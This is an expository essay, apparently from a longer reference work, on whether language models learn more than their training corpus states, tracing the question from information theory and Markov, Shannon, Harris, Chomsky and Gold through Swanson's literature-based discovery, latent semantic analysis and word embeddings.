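# Whether language models learn more than their training text says

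## What a language model learns from, and what going beyond the text can mean

A language model is a computer program that assigns probabilities to the next piece of a text, given the text before it. Developers build one by running a neural network over a large body of writing, called the corpus, and adjusting the network until its predictions fit. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude begin this way. They translate, write working code and answer questions in dozens of fields, and some of what they get right seems to appear nowhere in the corpus. Linguists, philosophers and information theorists disagree about how to explain this, and some doubt there is much to explain.

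### Predicting the next token

Before training, a program cuts the corpus into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) illustrates next-token prediction with the opening "So long and thanks for". In its example, the model gives a probability of 0.44 to "all", 0.33 to "the", 0.15 to "your" and 0.08 to "that". To produce text, a program picks one of these at random according to its probability, adds it to the end and runs the model again.

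Nobody has to mark the model's answers, because the corpus already contains the right token at every position. The training program looks up the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next, and takes the negative logarithm of it. The average over a text of T tokens is the loss:

loss = (1/T) × Σ −log₂ q(next token | tokens so far)

Here q is the model's probability, and base-2 logarithms give the loss in bits. Suppose the text is "trains run late" and the model gave the three words probabilities of 1/4, 1/2 and 1/8. The losses are 2, 1 and 3 bits, so the average is 2 bits per word. Training lowers this average by changing the network's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, in small steps.

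The loss estimates a quantity called cross-entropy, the average number of bits that someone would need to encode text with a code built from the model's predictions. If p stands for the real frequencies, it is:

H(p, q) = −Σ p(w) log₂ q(w)

Suppose that after "the coach was" travellers write "late" half of the time, and "full" and "cancelled" a quarter of the time each. A model that assigns exactly these probabilities needs ½×1 + ¼×2 + ¼×2 = 1.5 bits on average to record the next word. This is the entropy of the source, the average number of bits needed to record an outcome when the true distribution is known. A model that gives ¼ to "late", ¼ to "full" and ½ to "cancelled" needs 1.75 bits. No model given only "the coach was" can average less than 1.5 bits.

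Context can make a word easier to predict. Suppose half of the days are stormy, and travellers write "late" or "cancelled" equally often on stormy days and "late" or "full" equally often on fair ones. Someone who knows the weather faces 1 bit of uncertainty about the word, half a bit less than someone who doesn't. This reduction is the mutual information between the word and the weather, I(X, Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y). It is the same in both directions, so the word also carries half a bit of information about the weather. A reader who sees "cancelled" can work out that there was a storm, though the traveller never mentioned one. The weather is a latent variable, an unobserved cause of the text, and a model that tracked it would predict the text better.

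### Why storage is not enough

A model that only memorized passages would predict only those passages well. Researchers therefore measure loss on text they held back from training, where most longer sentences have no copy in the training corpus. A low loss on this text means the model has learned regularities that hold outside the passages it trained on. The check fails if the held-back text was accidentally included in the corpus, a problem known as contamination.

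A language model also has too little room to store all its training text. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained small models on random strings of tokens, where there is nothing to learn except the strings themselves, and found that the models stored about 3.6 bits per parameter. The paper mentions a 2024 model with 8 billion parameters and a training corpus of 15 trillion tokens. At 3.6 bits per parameter, that model would store roughly 29 billion bits, or one five-hundredth of a bit per token, while recording a single coin flip takes one bit. This is a long extrapolation, since the capacity tests stopped at about 20 million parameters. The number of bits per parameter also varies with the set-up. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports about 0.8 for a different family of models storing random labels, which would leave even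 less room.

When Morris and colleagues trained models on real text, the models stored individual samples until they were full, and loss on new text began to fall only after that. They suggest that a full model has to share information between samples, which forces it towards general patterns. They also gave models the first 32 tokens of a passage and checked whether they reproduced the rest word for word. Once the training set was large enough, the models did this about as often for passages outside the training set as for passages in it. So a verbatim completion does not prove that the model kept a copy. (A model that correctly completes "What is 2 to the power of 100?" may have stored the answer or calculated it.) However, the corpus had no duplicates, so we can infer little from this experiment about a speech or a prayer that appears thousands of times on the web.

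*Modelling Language* (2024) responds to an objection it traces to the researcher Veres, that language models are really "corpus models", tools only for exploring their training data. It contrasts them with JPEG files. A JPEG is meant to preserve one particular picture, while a language model is meant to work on text outside its training data too. Results on text held back from training support this reply, but ordinary held-back text closely resembles the corpus, so these results don't show how far the models generalize.

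### Base models and post-trained models

A model that has only learned to predict the next token of a corpus is a base model. The chatbots most people use have also gone through post-training. Jurafsky and Martin describe two stages. In instruction tuning, developers train the model further on questions and commands paired with suitable responses. In preference alignment, people usually pick the better of two continuations, and a reward-based algorithm then makes the model more likely to produce continuations like the ones they picked.

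Both stages add information that the corpus did not contain. People wrote the example responses and chose between the continuations, and where developers reward correct solutions, the reward carries information about which solutions are correct. If a chatbot then solves a problem that no passage in the corpus solves, the ability may come from the corpus or from the post-training. Testing what a model learns from text alone therefore requires a base model. Even a base model may show some effects of post-training, because recent web crawls contain plenty of text written by post-trained chatbots.

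A base model's failures are harder to interpret than its successes, because the model continues text, and a reasonable continuation of a question may be another question. Jurafsky and Martin avoid this problem by putting "Q:" before the question "Who wrote the book 'The Origin of Species'?" and "A:" after it, which makes "Charles" a likely next token, followed by "Darwin". A base model that doesn't answer a question without such a cue may still have learned the answer.

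### Four grades of support

The information a corpus contains on a given point falls into one of four grades, which an invented example can illustrate. The example corpus is a few hundred travel notes about two towns, Aldmere and Brack. One traveller writes that the coach between them takes forty minutes. A point like this, which a passage gives explicitly, is **stated**.

Another traveller puts Aldmere north of a monastery, and a third puts the monastery north of Brack. Nobody wrote that Aldmere is north of Brack, but it follows logically from the two notes together, so the corpus **entails** it. This grade includes more than easy inferences, since the axioms in a geometry textbook entail theorems that no one has yet proved.

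Visitors to Aldmere keep mentioning stoves, gloves and snow on the roofs, while visitors to Brack write about figs and shade. No note compares the temperatures. The pattern still makes it probable that Aldmere is the colder town, which makes the point **statistically implied**. It could be false, for instance if everyone happened to visit Aldmere in January. Bayes' rule gives the strength of the evidence:

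odds after reading = odds before reading × P(notes | Aldmere colder) / P(notes | Brack colder)

The fraction on the right is above 1 here, so the notes shift the odds towards Aldmere.

Whether Brack lies east or west of Aldmere may be impossible to learn from the notes. If they give journey times and show which places are north of others, but never mention a sunrise, a left turn or any landmark whose position the reader could know from elsewhere, then travellers in a mirror-image country, with east and west swapped, would write the same notes with the same probability. The fraction is then exactly 1, the odds don't change, and the point is **undetermined**. One remark about the evening sun over the road to Brack would change that, which is why it is so hard to show that a corpus of trillions of tokens leaves something undetermined.

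A model will still give some probability to "east". Futrell and Mahowald (2026), in *How linguistics learned to stop worrying and love the language models*, explain where such a preference comes from. A straight line and a wavy one can pass through exactly the same data points, so a learner that prefers the straight line cannot have got that preference from the points. The preference comes from the learner's inductive bias. When the text leaves a question undetermined, a right answer is therefore due to luck or to a bias that happens to suit the world. Bias matters in the other grades too, since even a strong pattern fits more than one hypothesis.

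Statistical implications can mislead, because they come from patterns in what people write. Jurafsky and Martin give the example "The professor said that he". After seeing it enough times, a model might learn to associate professors only with men. That pattern may be real in the corpus and still be a poor guide to who teaches at universities.

### Three ways an ability can exceed the text

The grades are meant for claims and do not apply neatly to abilities, since a manual can state every rule of chess without making its reader good at the game. People who report that a model "went beyond its training data" may mean any of three things, and each needs different evidence.

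Going beyond the text can mean performing a task that no passage demonstrates. Showing this requires a search of the corpus, which is difficult. Jurafsky and Martin point out that web corpora naturally contain lists of questions with answers, sentences with their translations and documents with their summaries, so the corpus may contain thousands of demonstrations of a task that looks new to the experimenter. A new instance of a familiar task is also much weaker evidence than a new task. For example, a model may add two numbers that never appeared together in its training text, but arithmetic is common on the web.

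They may mean that the model does something better than any of the authors it learned from. Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, write this as a formula, using an earlier definition:

R(h) > max R(fᵢ)

R is the average score on a set of test questions, h is the model, and the fᵢ are the individual authors, whom the paper calls experts. What a higher score shows depends heavily on the choice of questions. On a mixture of cryptography, international law and Dostoevsky, a model could have a higher average score than every author in the corpus and still lose to the cryptographer on cryptography. That would meet the definition and show breadth. Beating the specialists at their own subject is a stronger result, and the same formula covers it if all the questions come from that subject.

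Going beyond the text can also mean that an ability survives in a setting unlike the corpus. Abreu and colleagues give a strict version, in which no test input has any chance of appearing in the training data. That condition is clear for their artificial data, but absence from the corpus is too easy to satisfy in ordinary language, because almost any long paragraph is new as a string of words, even if its subject is familiar. An experimenter has to name the difference that is supposed to matter, such as a longer chain of reasoning or a new combination of subjects, and check that the corpus lacks it.

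A model can go beyond its training text in one of these senses but not another. For example, a model trained on games between weak chess players might play better than all of them, but it would still be doing a task that every page of its corpus demonstrates.

### The puzzle

People often doubt all of this on the grounds that language models only predict the next token. Gomes and Shyam (2024), in *On eavesdropping octopuses and stochastic parrots*, answer that prediction is how a model acquires language, and that this implies nothing about how the model can use it. Futrell and Mahowald (2026), in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, make a related point about the training data. People learn language from sounds, they note, and it would be odd to conclude that people can represent only sounds. Experiments are needed to determine what a given model represents.

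A harder version of the doubt makes no assumption about the inside of the model. Cross-entropy splits into two parts:

H(p, q) = H(p) + D(p‖q)

The first part is the entropy of the source, which training cannot change. The second, the divergence, is the average of log₂(p/q) over text drawn from the source, and it measures how far the model's probabilities are from the real ones. The lecture slides *Statistical methods in NLP* include a short proof that it is never negative. Because −log is convex, the average of −log(q/p) is at least −log of the average of q/p. The average of q/p is the sum of q over the outcomes the source can produce, which is at most 1, so the divergence is at least zero. It is zero only when q equals p.

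The best possible model of a source would match it exactly, including how often its writers are right or wrong. Training penalizes any departure from those frequencies, even one that would be an improvement. *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (2025) adds that as the fit improves, the model's text becomes harder to distinguish from the source's by any test that looks at the next stretch of tokens. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) describes the natural expectation that a model trained to imitate human-generated data should not outperform the people who generated it at what they were trying to do.

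Information theory also seems to rule out a model learning more than its training text contains. A trained model is the result of a calculation on the corpus, and a calculation cannot add information about anything outside its input. If the travel notes carry half a bit of information about the weather, anything a computer derives from the notes alone carries at most half a bit about it.

In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) count both arguments among three "apparent paradoxes" of information theory. The theorems hold, yet AlphaZero, a program given only the rules of its games and no human games to learn from, learned to play better than any human. Finzi and colleagues try to resolve the paradoxes by considering the learner's limited computing power.

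## 1913 to 1967: prediction from counts, and the first objections

### Markov's vowels

On January 23, 1913, the Russian mathematician Andrei Markov told the Imperial Academy of Sciences in St. Petersburg what he had found by counting letters in *Eugene Onegin*, Alexander Pushkin's novel in verse. As Hayes (2013) recounts in *First Links in the Markov Chain*, Markov had proved from 1906 onwards that the law of large numbers covers events that depend on one another as well as independent ones, and the novel gave him a real example. The law is the rule that the share of heads settles near one half over a long run of coin tosses. Pavel Nekrasov, a mathematician in Moscow, believed that it holds only for independent events. Crime statistics obey the law, so Nekrasov concluded that the acts behind them must be independent, and therefore free.

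Markov took the first 20,000 letters of the poem, ignoring spaces and punctuation, and sorted them into vowels and consonants. He found 8,638 vowels, or 43%. If neighbouring letters were independent, about 3,731 of the vowels would have another vowel right after them, but Markov counted 1,104.

Markov's totals imply that a vowel comes next 13% of the time after a vowel and 66% of the time after a consonant. Uncertainty about whether the next letter is a vowel falls from 0.99 bits with no context to 0.76 bits when the previous letter is known. A table of four numbers therefore predicts vowels and consonants in Pushkin's text better than their overall frequencies do. According to Link, in *Traces of the Mouth*, Markov wanted to check his theory on real material and made no further comment on the findings.

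Mathematicians now call this a Markov chain, a process in which the probability of the next event depends only on the current state. The state can include more of the past, such as the last two letters or the last ten, but the number of possible states grows exponentially with the number of letters.

### Shannon's artificial English

Claude Shannon of Bell Telephone Laboratories used Markov's chains to produce text. In *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, Shannon (1948) built a series of imitations of English, each matching more of the language's statistics than the one before. To get pairs of letters in the right proportions, he opened a book at random and copied a letter. He then opened it at another page, read on until he found that letter, and copied the one after it. He repeated this step with each new letter.

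When Shannon drew letters with equal probability, he got strings like "XFOML". Matching the frequencies of letter pairs in English gave "ON IE ANTSOUTINYS ARE", and matching those of triples gave "IN NO IST LAT WHEY CRATICT". When he matched the frequencies of word pairs, he got a text that begins "THE HEAD AND IN FRONTAL ATTACK ON AN ENGLISH WRITER". He noticed that the samples resembled English over stretches about twice as long as those the method took into account. For example, ten consecutive words from the last sample, "attack on an English writer that the character of this", could appear in a normal sentence.

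Every neighbouring pair of words in that run came from a book, but the ten words together very probably did not. A record of which words follow which is therefore enough to produce text that nobody wrote. However, such a record cannot handle a pair that has not turned up. A vocabulary of 8,727 words, a figure from Shannon's later work, allows about 76 million pairs, and most of them will be missing from any collection that a person could count by hand. Shannon stopped at word pairs because the next step would have taken an enormous amount of work.

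### The guessing game

In *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951), Shannon wanted to find out how predictable English is when a reader can use much more than the previous two or three letters. He wrote F_N for the average uncertainty about a letter when the N−1 letters before it are known. F₀, the uncertainty if all 26 letters are equally likely, is log₂ 26, or 4.70 bits. Using letter frequencies lowers the uncertainty to 4.14 bits, pair frequencies to 3.56 and triple frequencies to about 3.3. Nobody had frequency tables for longer sequences, but English speakers have absorbed much of the language's statistics, and Shannon found a way to measure that knowledge.

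In the simplest version of Shannon's experiment, a person guesses an unfamiliar passage one character at a time, with the space counted as a 27th letter. After a wrong guess, the experimenter gives the right character. One subject guessed 89 of 129 characters correctly. The passage describes a dim room with "a small oblong reading lamp on the desk". Once the subject had "rea", the next ten characters, "ding lamp" and a space, were all correct. Spelling helps with "ding", but "lamp" is easier for someone who knows what people put in dim rooms, and both kinds of knowledge count as statistics of English under Shannon's method.

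In the version that gives the measurement, the person keeps guessing until they get the character right, and the experimenter records the number of guesses for each character. In a passage of 102 characters, the subject needed one guess for 79 characters, two for 8, and more than five for only 8.

The list of numbers contains the same information as the passage. Shannon explained why by imagining an identical twin of the guesser, who would make the same guesses in the same situation. If a number is 3, the letter is the twin's third guess. By working through the numbers in order, the twin can recover the whole passage. The numbers are also much easier to analyse than English, because most of them are 1.

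To turn the guesses into bits, let q₁ be the share of characters that took one guess, q₂ the share that took two, and so on. For a guesser who always tries the most probable letter first, Shannon proved that

Σ i (qᵢ − qᵢ₊₁) log₂ i ≤ F_N ≤ −Σ qᵢ log₂ qᵢ

Suppose that a perfect guesser needs one guess for 80% of characters, two for 10% and three for 10%. The average uncertainty is highest, at 0.92 bits per character, if every position has one letter with a probability of 80% and two others with 10% each. It is lowest, at 0.3 × log₂ 3, or 0.48 bits, if the next letter is certain at 70% of positions and is one of three equally likely letters at the other 30%. The guesser would still need only one guess for 80% of the characters in that text (all of the 70%, and a third of the 30%). Since both texts produce the same guess counts, the counts only narrow the uncertainty to between 0.48 and 0.92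 bits.

Shannon ran the game on 100 samples from a biography of Thomas Jefferson. When the subject knew the preceding 100 letters, the first guess was right in 80 of the samples, and the bounds were 0.6 and 1.3 bits per letter.

These numbers are less precise than they look, because they rest on one hundred guesses at one book, and Shannon smoothed the data before he calculated them. He proved the lower bound only for ideal guessers, and used what he called rough calculations to argue that human mistakes do not invalidate it. He also reported that people generally do somewhat worse on newspapers, scientific writing and poetry. Even so, the upper bound is less than half of the 3.3 bits that remain after counting triples.

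Shannon called the difference from a fully random text redundancy:

redundancy = 1 − (entropy / highest entropy possible with the same symbols)

Shannon estimated in 1948 that English is about 50% redundant, counting patterns of up to roughly eight letters. He checked this partly by deleting letters from a text and having someone restore them. If a reader can restore a text after half its letters are deleted, the redundancy must be more than 50%. With 100 letters of context, he later put the entropy at around one bit per letter and the redundancy at roughly 75%. A language model has to learn this redundancy, which includes everything that makes the next piece of text easier to predict, from spelling rules to what a dim room is likely to contain.

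### What Shannon left out

Shannon wrote in 1948 that messages often have meaning, in that they refer to physical or conceptual things, but that this is "irrelevant to the engineering problem". A telephone line has to carry whatever people choose to say. Weaver concludes in *Brief Excerpts from Warren Weaver's Introduction* that a message full of meaning and pure nonsense can contain the same amount of information. He adds that the engineering side of communication may still matter for the study of meaning.

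Entropy and mutual information apply to any variables with probabilities, including the weather behind a traveller's note or the thought behind a remark. Shannon measured the uncertainty of letters given other letters. To measure how much the letters reveal about the world, he would have needed a record of the world alongside the text, which his guessing game did not include. His figure of one bit per letter therefore describes how predictable English is and does not measure what a reader could learn from it.

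### Distribution and meaning

Linguists were meanwhile asking what can be learned about a word from its surroundings. In *Distributional Structure* (1954), the American linguist Zellig Harris defined the distribution of an element as the sum of all its environments, meaning the other elements that occur around it and their positions. He held that a language can be described completely in terms of distribution, without using history or meaning.

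Harris's procedure for cutting speech into meaningful parts counts how many different sounds can come next in utterances that share a given utterance's first sound, then its first two sounds, and so on. It puts a tentative boundary where the count peaks. If we use letters instead of sounds, many can follow "kind" (kindly, kinder, kindred, kind of), but almost nothing but "e" can follow "kindn", so the boundary in "kindness" falls after "kind". The procedure finds the suffix without using its meaning or even the fact that English has suffixes. Harris added more steps to check and correct the results.

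Harris illustrated the link between meaning and distribution with the words "oculist", "eye-doctor" and "lawyer". As one collects more sentences, "oculist" and "eye-doctor" turn up in almost the same contexts, apart from sentences such as "An oculist is just an eye-doctor under a fancier name". "Lawyer" appears in some of these contexts but not in others, such as sentences about having one's eyes examined. Harris generalized that if A and B differ more in meaning than A and C do, the distributions of A and B will often differ more too.

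He thought one could roughly measure the difference in meaning between two words by comparing their environments, but not define a word's meaning fully that way, and he denied that form and meaning match one to one. A simple comparison of environments can also mislead. It would make "early" and "late" near-synonyms, because they fit most of the same sentences about coaches.

The British linguist J. R. Firth arrived at a similar idea separately, and textbooks quote his 1957 line, "You shall know a word by the company it keeps". Brunila and LaViolette (2022), in *What company do words keep?*, show that later researchers have read it too narrowly. Firth was describing one of several kinds of meaning, which he called meaning by collocation. Certain words tend to occur together, so a listener who hears one expects the other. His analysis always began from the "context of situation", which includes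 the people and objects present. A text corpus mostly lacks these, so by Firth's standards it records only part of a word's context.

The weak claim about distribution is that it is evidence of meaning, so knowing where a word occurs reduces one's uncertainty about what it means. A stronger claim is that distribution constitutes meaning, so someone who had the full distribution would have nothing further to learn. Harris's 1954 argument needs only the weak claim, though Brunila and LaViolette find him closer to the strong one in his later work, where form makes up the particular meanings of language. Sahlgren defends a version of the strong claim in *The Distributional Hypothesis* (2008), arguing that distributional representations are full accounts of linguistic meaning if one accepts the assumptions of the distributional approach.

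Experiments can support the weak claim, for instance by recovering facts about the world from word counts. They can't establish the strong claim in the same way, because two things can track each other very closely without being the same thing, as temperature and the height of the mercury in a thermometer do. Philosophers have since returned to the strong claim in the dispute over language models.

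### Colorless green ideas

The best-known attack on statistical accounts of grammar came from Harris's own student, Noam Chomsky. In *Syntactic Structures*, his book of 1957, Chomsky compared two strings of words:

- Colorless green ideas sleep furiously.
- Furiously sleep ideas green colorless.

English speakers recognize "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" as grammatical, though it makes no sense, and reject "Furiously sleep ideas green colorless." Chomsky thought it fair to assume that neither string, nor any part of either, had ever occurred in English discourse. Any statistical model, he argued, would then rule out both as equally remote from English. He concluded that being grammatical cannot be the same as being probable.

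The argument works against a table of counts like Shannon's. If neither "green ideas" nor "ideas green" has occurred, the table gives no basis for preferring one to the other. But in 1954 Harris had already preferred another kind of description, which groups elements into classes and describes how the classes combine. He considered it of little interest to list how often each element occurs next to each other element. He similarly explained that speakers who have heard "periodic", "periodicity" and "analytic" can form "analyticity" without having heard it, because they have noticed how the parts of earlier words combine.

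Fernando Pereira turned classes into a numerical answer in 2000, in *Formal Grammar and Information Theory*. His model predicts a word in two stages. The previous word v gives a probability to each class c, and each class gives a probability to each word w:

P(w | v) = Σ P(c | v) × P(w | c), summed over the classes

Suppose the word after "green" belongs to a class of nouns 80% of the time, and "ideas" makes up one in a thousand uses of that class. Ignoring the other classes, the model gives "ideas" a probability of 0.0008 after "green", even if the two never appear together in its training text. For the reverse order, suppose an adjective follows "ideas" 4% of the time, and "green" makes up one in a thousand of those adjectives. The probability is then 0.00004, twenty times lower. These ratios multiply along the sentence, so a factor of twenty at each of the four pairs of neighboring words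 would give a combined factor of 160,000 in favor of the original order.

Pereira trained such a model, with 16 classes, on newspaper text that had no labels marking words as nouns or adjectives. The classes were latent variables, and the training method adjusted them to make the text more probable. The model gave Chomsky's grammatical string a probability about 200,000 times that of the reversed string.

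This refutes a premise of the argument, that a statistical model must treat all unseen strings alike. The conclusion partly survives, because no single cut-off in probability can separate grammatical strings from the rest. Each extra word multiplies a sentence's probability by another factor below 1, so a long grammatical sentence usually has a lower probability than a short ungrammatical one. Comparing two orders of the same words avoids this problem. Chomsky's pair is now useless for testing language models because so many web pages quote the famous sentence.

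### Gold's theorem

In 1967, E. Mark Gold raised a different, mathematical objection in *Language Identification in the Limit*. He asked whether a learner who sees only correct sentences can be sure of finding the right grammar. In his setting, a teacher picks a language from a family known to the learner and presents its sentences in any order, with repetitions allowed, as long as every sentence eventually appears. The learner names a language after each sentence and succeeds if, from some point on, it always names the right one.

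A small family of languages shows the difficulty. Language 1 contains "the coach was late" and "the coach was very late". Language 2 also allows "very very late", Language 3 allows up to three "verys", and so on. The family also includes an unlimited language, which allows any number.

A cautious learner always names the smallest language that fits. If the teacher picked Language 3, this learner will settle on it once a sentence with three "verys" has appeared. If the teacher picked the unlimited language, the learner will keep raising its answer forever. A bolder learner jumps to the unlimited language after, say, five "verys". But if the teacher picked Language 5, that answer is too large, and every later sentence will still fit it. The learner could correct its mistake only if someone told it that six "verys" are not allowed, which nobody does in this setting.

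Any learner that succeeds on all the limited languages, however clever its strategy, fails on the unlimited one. The teacher can repeat the sentences of Language 1 until the learner names Language 1, which it must eventually do. The teacher then adds "very very late" and repeats the sentences of Language 2 until the learner names Language 2, and continues in the same way through the larger languages. If this goes on forever, the teacher presents every sentence of the unlimited language, but the learner changes its answer infinitely often and never settles on the right one.

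Gold's general result covers any family of languages that includes every finite language and at least one infinite one. Even the languages that finite-state machines can produce form such a family. Cheng and Cotterell (2026) add in *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language from Textual Corpora* that Dana Angluin worked out in 1980 exactly which families a learner can identify from correct sentences. They also say that the expressive grammars linguists propose for human languages do not meet her condition.

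The theorem depends heavily on the set-up. If the unlimited language is removed from the family above, the cautious learner always succeeds. Gold's set-up also allows the teacher to present sentences in the most misleading order, and how often a sentence appears carries no information. Gold suggested that the range of possible human languages might be narrower than the models of the time allowed, or that children might receive corrections that observers fail to notice.

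### Learning from what does not occur

If a learner can use frequencies, the absence of a sentence can count as evidence. Suppose one grammar allows up to two "verys" and another allows up to five, and that speakers use every permitted number equally often. Each number from zero to two then has a probability of one in three under the smaller grammar and one in six under the larger, so each sentence with two "verys" or fewer doubles the odds in favour of the smaller grammar. After twenty sentences with no third "very", the odds have shifted by a factor of about a million, and a learner that had chosen too large a grammar would switch to the smaller one.

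James Horning developed this idea in his 1969 Stanford thesis, *A Study of Grammatical Inference*. He showed that a learner can identify probabilistic context-free grammars, in which each rule for building phrases has a probability, from correct sentences alone. He assumed that such a grammar produces the sentences and that each is drawn independently from the same distribution. The learner must also start by giving the true grammar a nonzero probability, and have time to search the possible grammars one by one. But real sentences depend on the ones before them, and the search is far too slow for anything like English.

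Rare forms also remain a difficulty. If speakers of the larger language used a third "very" only once in a thousand sentences, the odds would shift by a factor of a thousand only after about 6,900 sentences without one.

Nick Chater and Paul Vitányi dropped the independence assumption in 2007, in *'Ideal Learning' of Natural Language*. Their learner uses a method of prediction due to Ray Solomonoff, which combines the predictions of all possible computer programs and gives a program of K bits a weight of 2 to the power of −K. Shorter descriptions of the text therefore count for more. If a program of K bits produces the text with probabilities p, the learner's probability q for any stretch of text is at least 2 to the power of −K times p. Taking logarithms gives

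−log₂ q(text) ≤ −log₂ p(text) + K

Over a text of any length, then, the learner wastes at most K bits in total compared with someone who knows the true process.

This also limits overshooting. If the learner at some point gives a probability δ to continuations that speakers would never produce, it wastes on average at least −log₂(1 − δ) bits there, which is at least 1.44 × δ. Since the total waste is at most K bits, the δs should sum to at most about 0.69 × K. The learner may still overshoot badly at times, but it can't keep doing so. For a process that a million-bit program could describe, δ should average less than one in a million per token over a trillion tokens.

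Chater and Vitányi assume that some computer program, possibly with random choices in it, could generate the text. Their learner also needs unlimited computation, so no real machine can carry out its method exactly. K is hard to estimate because the program has to describe everything that shapes the text, including the writers' knowledge and habits as well as their grammar. If speakers sometimes make slips, the learner will learn to predict those too.

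### Where matters stood in 1967

In 1967, Horning's proof was still two years away and Pereira's calculation more than thirty. According to Cheng and Cotterell, the classical answer to how much of a language one can learn from text alone is largely negative. Brunila and LaViolette write that probabilistic methods returned to computational linguistics in the mid-1980s and early 1990s, after the rationalism of Chomsky and others had overshadowed them for decades.

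Gold's theorem is a proof, so later language models cannot refute it. They can test whether its conditions resemble learning from real text, where some sentences are far more common than others and the learner starts with biases of its own. They bear more directly on Chomsky's premise about unseen strings, and on how much the distribution of words reveals about meaning. They provide less evidence about how children learn. Chomsky's later argument from the poverty of the stimulus holds that children hear too little language to learn grammar without inborn help, and a model trained on trillions of tokens is given vastly more language than any child hears.

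## 1986 to 2019: facts recovered from texts that never state them

### Fish oil and Raynaud's syndrome

In 1986 the information scientist Don Swanson proposed a treatment for Raynaud's syndrome, in which blood vessels in the fingers and toes close up in the cold, by combining papers whose authors had apparently not read one another's work. *EpiphaNet*, a paper on software for this kind of search, describes his reasoning. A few papers reported that Raynaud's patients had thicker blood and stiffer red blood cells than normal. Others, which did not mention Raynaud's, reported that dietary fish oil makes blood thinner and red cells more flexible. Swanson suggested that fish oil might help Raynaud's patients, an idea nobody had published before.

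Swanson described the general pattern in *Undiscovered Public Knowledge* (1986). One literature links A to B and another links B to C, but nobody has written that A bears on C. He compared 25 articles on fish oil with 34 on Raynaud's and found that their citations did not reveal the connection.

The papers made it more probable that fish oil would help, but they did not prove it. Thick blood might be a result of the disease and not a cause, or the oil might change it too little to matter. *Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon* reports a controlled trial with 32 patients. Among those with the primary form, which has no underlying disease, the researchers could trigger an attack at the start in 11 who took fish oil and nine who took olive oil. At a visit six or twelve weeks later, they could no longer do so in five of the 11 and one of the nine. Patients with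 the secondary form did not benefit. Swanson cited an early report of the trial as support for his argument, though the groups were small and the difference was only just significant (p = 0.05).

Swanson found other links in the same way, including one between magnesium and migraine. Bekhuis (2006), in *Conceptual biology, hypothesis discovery, and text mining*, notes that two literatures can also seem connected merely because they share general medical vocabulary. Swanson's software filtered out such words, but a person still had to judge the rest. (Later experiments ask whether large language models can join facts from separate documents by themselves.)

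### Latent semantic analysis

Latent semantic analysis finds indirect connections between words without anyone reading the passages they appear in. It starts with a table of how many times each word occurs in each passage, then approximates the table using a small number of patterns.

Suppose a corpus has three passages. The first mentions an oculist and eyes, the second an eye-doctor and eyes, and the third a lawyer and a court. In a table of how often each word appears in each passage, the row for "oculist" is (1, 0, 0) and the row for "eye-doctor" is (0, 1, 0), so the two rows don't overlap. A calculation called singular value decomposition splits this table into three patterns. The strongest is what the two eye passages share, the second is the legal passage, and the weakest is the contrast between the two eye passages. If we keep only the two strongest patterns, the row for "lawyer"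 remains (0, 0, 1), but the rows for "oculist" and "eye-doctor" both become (½, ½, 0), even though the two words never appear in the same passage.

The discarded contrast was a real feature of the corpus, but the method treats it as an accident of who wrote which passage. This assumption is an inductive bias, and a test is needed to show whether it suits the language.

In *A Solution to Plato's Problem* (1997), Thomas Landauer and Susan Dumais applied the method to about 30,000 encyclopedia articles (4.6 million words). They tested it on 80 synonym questions from an English exam for foreign students, such as whether "levied" is closest to "imposed", "believed", "requested" or "correlated". With about 300 dimensions, the method answered 64% correctly, about the same as the average for applicants to American colleges from non-English-speaking countries. Corrected for guessing, its score was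 more than three times its score with the unreduced table.

Landauer and Dumais also estimated that about three quarters of the method's gains in word knowledge came from passages that did not contain the word being tested. To reach this figure, they varied the size of the corpus and replaced some occurrences of the tested words with nonsense words. They then fitted a formula to the test scores:

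score = a × log(b × T) × log(c × S)

Here T is the total number of passages, S is the number that contain the tested word, and a, b and c are constants. They used the formula to calculate what a schoolchild reading about 50 paragraphs a day would gain. One extra paragraph only slightly improves the score for each word it doesn't contain, but there are tens of thousands of those words, and their small gains add up to more than the larger gains for the words it does contain.

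The estimate therefore depends on extending a fitted curve from an encyclopedia to a child's reading. It also describes the method rather than children, who also learn from conversation. A passage without "levied" may still contain "imposed", the correct answer, so part of the indirect gain may come from learning the answer words better. The method cannot learn anything about a word that never appears in the text, because that word has no row in the table. But the experiment does show that passages can make a word's representation more accurate even when they don't contain the word.

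### Pointwise mutual information

Raw counts make common words look related to everything. Pointwise mutual information, or PMI, corrects for this by comparing how often two words occur together with how often they would do so by chance:

PMI(x, y) = log₂ [P(x, y) / (P(x) × P(y))]

Pointwise mutual information (PMI) is zero if two words are unrelated, and 1 bit if they occur together twice as often as they would by chance. Its average over all pairs of outcomes is the mutual information. In the earlier weather example, "cancelled" and a storm occur together on a quarter of days, compared with an eighth by chance, so their PMI is 1 bit. The same is true of "full" and fair weather, and "late" has a PMI of zero with both kinds of weather. The average is half a bit, as before.

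The following table gives invented counts of how often three words occur near "eyes", "court" and "office", with the PMI in brackets. "Oculist" and "eye-doctor" never occur near each other.

| | eyes | court | office |
|---|---|---|---|
| oculist | 7 (0.81) | 1 (−2) | 8 (0) |
| eye-doctor | 14 (0.81) | 2 (−2) | 16 (0) |
| lawyer | 3 (−2) | 21 (0.81) | 24 (0) |

The table holds 96 pairs, of which 16 involve "oculist" and 24 involve "eyes". We would expect the two words to occur together 16 × 24 / 96 = 4 times by chance. They occur together 7 times, so their PMI is log₂(7/4), or 0.81.

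Researchers often compare two rows by their cosine, which is 1 when the rows are proportional and −1 when they are exact opposites. "Oculist" and "lawyer" have a cosine of 0.68 on the raw counts, mostly because both often occur near "office", but −0.69 on the PMI values. "Oculist" and "eye-doctor" have a cosine of 1 on both the counts and the PMI values. Linguists call this relationship second-order co-occurrence because the words are connected only through their neighbours.

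### What word2vec computes

In 2013 Tomas Mikolov and colleagues at Google released word2vec, a program that learns an embedding for each word, usually a list of a few hundred numbers. *What Large Language Models Know* (2024) reports that in GloVe, a similar method, the ten words closest to "queen" include "princess", "Elizabeth", "coronation" and "crown".

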